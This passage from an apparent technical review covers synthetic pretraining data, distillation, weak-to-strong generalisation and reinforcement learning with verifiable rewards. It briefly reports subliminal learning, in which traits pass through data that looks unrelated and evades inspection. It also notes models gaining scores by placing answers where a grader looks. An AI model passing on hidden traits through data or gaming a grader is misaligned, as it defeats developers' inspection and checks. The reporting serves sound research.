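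They got more out of the same pages by combining related texts into what they call megadocs. In the simpler version, they joined all the rewrites of a page end to end and put the original last. In the other, they cut the original into pieces and had Llama write a passage of reasoning between consecutive pieces. With 32 generated texts per page, the first method was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much human text, and the second 1.80 times. The advantage of megadocs over separate rewrites also grew as they generated more text.

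Megadocs seem to work mainly because they delay overfitting. The best settings allowed about five times as many training steps as ordinary rewrites did. The order probably matters because a rewrite usually has less detail than its source, so predicting the source from the rewrite is harder and more instructive. In the earlier chess experiment, models likewise learned more from predicting the moves when they saw the final board first.

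Llama 3.1 8B had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of these gains may come from knowledge it already had. Kim and colleagues were most worried about this for the version with reasoning. They point out that a model five times larger gained more from the same synthetic text, though one might expect a stronger model to need the generator's help less. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and they could not afford to train a capable generator from scratch.

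Even the best result is equivalent to less than doubling the human text. If β = 0.3 in the data scaling law, 1.8 times as much data would cut the reducible loss by about 16%.

### How much of the gain depends on the test

Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens to compare prompts, rewriters and source texts. In each run, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic and half human-written, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

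The choice of prompt made the biggest difference. With the same Gemma rewriter, documents rewritten as mathematics problems averaged 15.3 points, tables 14.8, lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, tutorials 14.3 and encyclopedia-style text 13.1. DCLM, the best human-written web dataset in the comparison, scored 13.8, above the encyclopedia-style text but below the other four. All the rewrites came from a different web dataset, which scored 11.8 without synthetic text, so even the encyclopedia-style rewrites improved on their source.

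The average also hides large differences between tests. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test. A gain that large on one of 12 tests can add about 1.6 points to the average, while the four new formats beat DCLM by an average of 2.8 points. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, and the table prompt includes an instruction to end with a question about the table. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the table format scored 7.7 and DCLM scored 9.3.

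Mixing in human text restores some of that common sense. Models trained only on tutorials averaged 12.3, while those trained on the half-and-half mixture averaged 14.3. Niklaus and colleagues found slightly fewer overlaps with test questions in the rewritten text than in its source, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorised answers. They caution that a closer match to a benchmark's format is not the same as better training data.

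The best share of rewritten text depends on the test too:

| Study | What it measured | Best rewritten share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on varied human text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on varied human text | Rises to 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on correct answers to general questions | Approaches 77% in projections |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60% to 80% |
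| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on mathematics and code answers | Rises to 100% |

The studies' results are fairly consistent when grouped by how each study measured performance, though they don't point to a single best recipe. A model needs mostly human writing in its training data to predict human writing well, but it can use much more rewritten text for exam questions, and especially for mathematics and code. This difference may also explain why the Phi models did so well on benchmarks even though Kang and colleagues got disappointing results from generated textbooks.

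A corpus made entirely of synthetic text can show the same split. *It's All Training* reports that models trained on SYNTH, which Pleias generated from Wikipedia articles, had the highest scores for their size on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, despite training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than competing models. One of them declined to answer for about 67% of subjects outside the source articles, versus 7% for a comparable web-trained model. On the benchmarks Niklaus and colleagues chose, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. They trained on SYNTH for only 21 billion tokens, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

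### Larger models and longer training

The most pessimistic forecast comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which measures the value of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh token's. In its experiments, that value fell as models grew and as human text became more plentiful. At 20 human tokens per parameter, repeating the original text beat paraphrasing it for models above about 190 million parameters. The law fitted to these results implies that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters, but the largest model in the experiments had 600 million.

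Roberts and colleagues have since trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which 32% of the text was rewritten by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The larger model's average loss on 16 sources of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on web text alone with the same total compute. The 22-billion-parameter model also predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. A model trained on rewritten text can therefore outperform the model that rewrote it.

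This contradicts the forecast, but less than it appears to from the averages. A third of the improvement came from a single source, a collection of computer code. Eight sources of encyclopedia, news, academic and general web text together accounted for about 4% of it, and on two of them the rewrites increased the loss very slightly. The web text used for training contained little code, but the rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on plenty, so its knowledge probably produced much of the gain. The forecast was about loss on new pages from the training corpus, which is ordinary web text, and the 22-billion-parameter model improved very little on text of that kind.

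Two other projects tested synthetic text over longer training runs. In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on benchmarks when trained on DatologyAI's mixture of rewriting styles, compared with 56.6% when trained on web text. With the mixture, it matched the final web-text score after 23 billion tokens, or 7.7 times faster. Gains from a single format, such as questions and answers or textbooks, levelled off during these runs, while gains from the mixture were still growing at a trillion tokens.

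DatologyAI had a commercial interest in this result, and the comparison favours its method in at least one way. The company rewrote carefully selected pages, while the web baseline was barely filtered, so some of the 7.7-fold speed-up comes from choosing better pages. The difference between varied and uniform rewriting is more convincing because it agrees with what Niklaus and colleagues saw with their two rewriters.

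The other project is SynthLLM, from Microsoft and several universities. It starts from existing Llama models, so it is a study of continued training and says less about training from scratch. As Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, the system selects web pages about mathematics, extracts concepts from them, and combines concepts from different pages into new questions. Other models then write the answers. The researchers measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with up to 4.5 billion tokens of this text and extrapolated from there:

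| Model | 4.5 billion tokens (measured) | 300 billion (projected) | 1 trillion (projected) | 4 trillion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 71.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues measured steady improvement up to 4.5 billion tokens, on one subject and one test. They conclude that gains start to diminish at around 300 billion tokens, and people often summarize the study with this figure. It is a projection to 67 times more text than they used. The projections also show the smaller model overtaking the larger one by a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that the curves are unreliable that far out.

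Rewriting may help for several reasons, and better formatting seems the least likely to keep producing gains. Its gains levelled off quickly, and post-training can teach a model to answer questions anyway. Cleaner text should remain useful, but mostly to developers whose human-written text is poor. Rewrites still helped when Roberts and colleagues switched from their usual web dataset to DCLM, but less than before.

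Restating text in varied ways has better prospects because developers will have more compute for each page of human text. With only 5 billion human tokens, the best share of rewritten text in the training data for a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold. But in the experiment with 32 versions of each page, further ordinary rewriting brought almost no additional improvement.

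### What developers disclose

Developers now use rewritten text on a scale far beyond these experiments. One example is Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters that DatologyAI worked on. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which about 6.5 trillion are rewritten web pages. The full data mix had 20 trillion tokens, and Trinity trained on 17 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about 40%.

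The synthetic share is harder to calculate from other reports. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of it from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. Those datasets combine filtered web pages with synthetic text, so not all of that 70% is synthetic. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic text among the ingredients of an 8.2-trillion-token corpus. One of its pipelines generates reasoning and agent data from existing documents, and another writes about chosen topics, so the model learned from both main recipes.

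The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. *BeyondWeb* reports that the developers of GPT-5 and Grok have described substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it, but the paper gives no amounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the synthetic share of their pretraining text, the prompts and models that produced it, or comparisons with the same model trained without it. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model, which is large for a public experiment of this kind, but their compute budget allowed for only about 75 billion tokens, while Trinity trained on more than 200 times as many.

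## Learning from a stronger model: what a student can gain

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or better trained. The information comes from the teacher itself. When a model rewrites web pages, by contrast, most of the information comes from the pages, and a small rewriter does about as well as a large one. Distillation can improve the student a great deal for far less than the teacher cost. The student's gain depends on what the teacher's outputs contain and how much of that the student can use.

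### Three ways to copy a model

The simplest method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss. At each position, the student sees which token the teacher chose, but not the probabilities the teacher gave the other tokens. Suppose that after "she poured the" the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4. A single answer contains only one of these words, so the student needs many answers to learn the proportions.

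A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can pass on the proportions directly. At each position, the student then minimises

−Σ p_T(a) ln p_S(a)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sum covers every token a in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Training on sampled answers has the same target on average, so the full probabilities mainly remove noise. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal them, so outsiders mostly have to work from text.

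Both methods train the student on text it didn't write. When it later answers a question by itself, an early mistake can lead to a situation that the training text never covered, and further mistakes follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then assigns a probability to each token, and the token's score is

ln p_T − ln p_S

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9, and training makes that token less likely. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Thinking Machines, which offers a model-training service, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that led to this mistake received large penalties, but the wrong final answer did not, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

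This version gives the student one number per token. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each step gives the student more information but takes more memory. As a compromise, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares only the student's 16 most probable tokens.

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer, however long, so it provides much less feedback than on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on sampled answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the time spent training the teacher.

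According to the report, only distillation increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. That share rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, or one more problem on a 30-question exam. The gain on the 2025 exam was also one problem, so this is only weak evidence that distillation taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

### From imitating ChatGPT to distilling reasoning

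In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

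Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31, the two larger models scored as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

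Gudibande and colleagues found that training on broad conversations made models worse at factual questions, while a small targeted dataset closed much of the gap with ChatGPT. The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the conversations. Before training, a model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards it did so in 81%, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that raters without expertise or much time had mistaken a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

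*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports much better results with technically the same method. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a large model that reasons at length before it answers. It then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from this model, without applying reinforcement learning to them. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

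| Test | 32B model, distilled | 32B model, reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 57.2% | 40.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model won the comparison on all four tests but scored below its teacher on each. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to train the teacher.

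The most important change since 2023 was probably in the content of the samples. A finished answer to a factual question teaches the student that one fact, while a worked solution with its intermediate steps, checks and corrections shows a procedure the student can use on other problems. The scores of the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, fit this explanation. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost to it on GPQA Diamond, which requires considerable scientific knowledge, by 33.8% to 49.9%.

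DeepSeek also used about nine times as many samples as the 2023 study and trained newer base models. Gudibande and colleagues themselves found that a larger base model helped more than additional imitation data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. DeepSeek tested its distilled models on mathematics, science and code, not on recall of everyday facts, so its success does not overturn the earlier finding about factual knowledge.

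### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

It seems natural to choose the best teacher available, but this can backfire. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the teacher's full probabilities. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, L_T. In simplified form, their law for the student's loss is

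L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. The second term measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, but the factor g rises because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first the student benefits. Past a certain point, the imitation gets worse faster than the teacher gets better, and the student's loss goes up. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Where it begins depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by training alone, so a larger or longer-trained student can use a better teacher.

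The law also predicts when distillation beats ordinary training. If a teacher already exists, distillation works better up to an amount of data or compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up and can do better. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student always does better to spend the compute on the student directly. These results are about loss on English web text and may not carry over exactly to reasoning or on-policy methods.

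In post-training, a student model can get worse by learning from a better teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model that had already improved through reinforcement learning. When the student learned from its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained. It fell back to about the same level when the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student.

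The two teachers came from the same training pipeline, and the larger one had apparently learned little that the smaller one had not. When Li and colleagues instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained with further reinforcement learning, an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter student improved substantially. A higher benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a teacher can teach a student anything new. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's token scores become less reliable later in a long answer, which could limit the method for agents that work through many steps.

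### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student can surpass its teacher in some areas because it usually has other data, including everything from its own pretraining. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which implies only that a model can't contain more information than all its training data. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then restored most of the lost skill through distillation, using the original model as the teacher. The student's instruction-following score rose to 83%, and it scored 41% on questions about the documents, compared with 18% for its teacher.

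A student can also pass a teacher on the very task the teacher labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak teacher's labels, mistakes included.
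3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of this gap using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2.

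A student can outperform its teacher partly because random errors cancel out. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the student sees many questions that follow the same rule. A student that learns the majority answer will be right about 84% of the time with five labels per rule, and about 98% with 25. Pretraining helps because the large model may already recognise which questions follow the same rule.

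Every label shares the teacher's systematic errors, so they don't cancel out. They leave a minimum error that more labels can't reduce, as in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula for mixed data. For example, if a teacher model has learned a myth as fact, its samples will consistently repeat it.

A student can still avoid some of the teacher's systematic errors if it stops training before it has learned them, or if it can't easily represent them. But *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* notes that the student's advantage disappears with enough teacher-labelled examples. Busbridge and colleagues built the same limit into their law, so a sufficiently capable student with unlimited data from the teacher ends up at exactly the teacher's loss.

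Later work has also found cases where the student does worse than its weak teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as those a poor camera might produce, after the weak teacher had been trained on different data. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of them. So weak supervision is least dependable when the teacher has to label unfamiliar material, which is also when a developer would most like to use it.

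Students copy habits as well as errors. The ChatGPT imitations became less toxic as they trained on more of its output, because they learned to decline the same kinds of request. Traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats produced only sequences of numbers, but students trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession too. A developer could therefore read the whole dataset without finding anything to remove.

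Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in an open Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the models where the effect is most reliable.

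### Spreading a capability and extending the frontier

Another experiment by Thinking Machines compares the compute needed to find an ability with the compute needed to copy it. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute. The student needs less because it learns an approach that already works, while reinforcement learning has to try many approaches to find one.

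Distillation can reproduce an ability in smaller models with much less compute. It may not by itself advance the frontier of what models can do, since somebody has to build the teacher first. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion from its own results, that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation may still contribute to new abilities, because a student that combines its teacher's skills with other knowledge may do something neither model could do before, and models that need less compute leave more of it for research. But a student's matching its teacher on a benchmark is not evidence of a new ability.

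People often treat the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, as a measure of how fast abilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on tests with private data (8 to 10 months) than on tests with public data (4 to 6 months).

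None of these figures shows how much of the catching up is due to distillation from closed models. Open developers also have their own data, compute and reinforcement learning, and they may distil from their own larger models, as DeepSeek did. The measure also depends on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out. After another 29 days it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. To isolate the effect of distillation, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a closed model's outputs.

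## Training a model on its own answers after they have been checked

A developer with the best available model has no stronger model to copy, but it can have its own model attempt problems many times, check the attempts, and train the model on the results. The check adds outside information about which attempts are right. Developers have made large gains in mathematics and programming this way, but researchers disagree about whether the model acquires new abilities or only becomes more reliable at using old ones.

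### From keeping good answers to rewarding them

The simplest version is rejection sampling:

1. Collect problems that a verifier can check, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. Have the model write several solutions to each problem.
3. Run the verifier and throw away the solutions that fail.
4. Fine-tune the model on the solutions that pass, then return to step 2 with the new model.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used a loop like this in STaR, an early method for teaching language models to reason, in 2022. They kept the model's written reasoning whenever it led to the right answer. When it didn't, they told the model the answer and asked it to explain how to get there. This produced some training text even for problems the model could not yet solve.

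Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the last two steps. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In GRPO, one of the most common algorithms, the size of the change depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

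A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Rejection sampling would have trained the model only on the two that passed.

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because every reward then equals the average and every weight is zero.

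### When a model can check its own work

The loop would be useful for far more tasks if the model could check the answers itself. The hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it is with sudoku. Solving a 4-by-4 grid may take some trial and error, but checking a finished one only means looking at four rows, four columns and four boxes. For sudokus of arbitrary size, finding a solution is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the grid grows, but checking a solution remains quick.

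Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far this applies to language models. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered them, minus the accuracy before. They had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. The table shows results for two Qwen2 models, including two ways of setting the filter for the factual questions:

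| Task | Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 7 billion | 29.1% | −0.05 to 0.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 72 billion | 41.5% | −0.05 to 0.3 |
| 4-by-4 sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4-by-4 sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering barely improved accuracy on factual questions for models of any size, because a model needs the same fact to recognise the right answer as to produce it. In theory, checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, but only the largest models benefited from filtering, which roughly tripled their accuracy. The smaller models apparently could not check a grid reliably.

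The smallest models also gained nothing on school and competition mathematics. Among larger models, filtering removed a greater share of the remaining errors as pretraining compute increased, at least with the more reliable ways of checking. A model therefore seems to need substantial pretraining before it can improve itself.

The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size tested, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning to put the answer where the grading program looked for it, rather than from better mathematics.

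### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a computational explanation for how a model that judges itself can improve, even for two rounds, without information from outside. Finding the most probable complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case because there are so many possible answers, but calculating the probability of an answer already written down is easy. A developer can therefore draw many samples, keep the one the model rates highest, and train the model to give that answer straight away. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening.

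Their reinforcement-learning version maximises a reward r while penalising movement away from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best possible result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_base(y) is its probability under the base model. In the purest case, the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, and the expression becomes π_base(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.5, the power is 3. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at 78%, 17% and 5%.

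Sharpening makes a model give its most probable answer more often, without teaching it new answers. This helps when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model repeats the error more often. In tests on seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat the usual approach of taking the most probable token at each step, so the most probable answer is often a good choice.

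A verifier determines which answers the sharpening favors. If r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If this factor is 100, a success rate of 5% rises to 84%, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 rises only to about 1%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms in this family cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

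The formula treats each problem separately, though. Training a neural network on one problem changes parameters that it also uses on others, so it may begin to solve problems it was never rewarded for solving. The main dispute about RLVR is over how often this happens.

### What repeated attempts measure

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try many times. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

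pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 9.7% |

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 tries. If its success rate is 1 in 10,000, a training run that makes 16 attempts per visit to the problem has a 0.16% chance of producing any reward on each visit, so it would need about 600 visits on average to get one useful signal.

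Training can raise a model's average pass@1 on a test while lowering its average pass@k. For example, a base model might solve one of a test's two problems 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, but its pass@256 is over 99%, because it will almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 nearly triples to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

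### The case that RLVR adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their tests. They compared base or instruction-tuned models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks, with k as high as 1,024. The RLVR-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k increased, typically when it reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

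With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. The results were similar on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

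They also found that the trained model could solve almost no competition problems that the base model could not. In a check of only two problems, the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, as one would expect if training had only selected among solutions the base model could already produce. A distilled model of the same size beat the base model at every k, apparently because it had learned ways of reasoning from its teacher that the base model lacked.

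There is strong evidence that these training runs narrowed what the models could solve. The conclusion that RLVR can't do more than this was always weaker, because the runs were fairly short and the base model could already solve many of the problems.

### Longer runs and more attempts

Nvidia's 2025 ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, and the researchers reported that the model developed solution strategies that the base model lacked. A later version stopped improving after 3,000 steps.

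*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. They reasoned that a small sample can miss good answers, and that training may then accidentally make those answers less likely. After another 174 hours of training on 64 GPUs, the average score rose from 61.7% to 63.0% in mathematics and from 52.0% to 54.2% in programming. Continuing with 16 attempts for 134 hours raised the scores by only 0.3 and 0.7 points.

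So the plateau came partly from too little exploration. But a gain of 1 to 2 points is small for that much compute, and these pass@1 scores don't show whether the model could solve anything its base model could not.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that the studies reporting expanded ability each made a different change. ProRL trained for longer. Others added attempts from outside the model, counted only answers with sound reasoning, or let the model interact with its environment for more turns. Each result may be correct without showing that the standard recipe expands ability.

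### Problems gained and problems lost

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) explains most directly why pass@k falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise this figure, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Standard RLVR makes most of its updates on such problems.

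In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

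Some of those new solutions may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. An experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which leaves no training signal when every attempt fails, but their version skipped that step and gave each failure a reward of −1. The model therefore learned to avoid its usual mistakes, which left more probability for other answers. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, but slightly lowered pass@1.

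The result also depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The most common outcome was again higher pass@1 and lower pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Training on mathematics alone also changed coverage on one set of programming problems, and adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of that change.

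They then compared the strategies in the Qwen model's solutions before and after training. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that a strategy is new, since one that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 72% of the time. RLVR may well have taken strategies that the base model rarely used and made them common.

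Researchers can study this process more closely in chess, where they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with RLVR. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it moved some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This explains why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 barely changed for all but the smallest model. A move with a probability just below 5% isn't very rare when a model gets many attempts, though, so the earlier model may already have been able to find these moves.

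### Putting known skills together

A model might also solve new problems by combining skills it learned separately. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models first learned individual functions such as f and g, without seeing f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions, and they transferred this ability to new settings.

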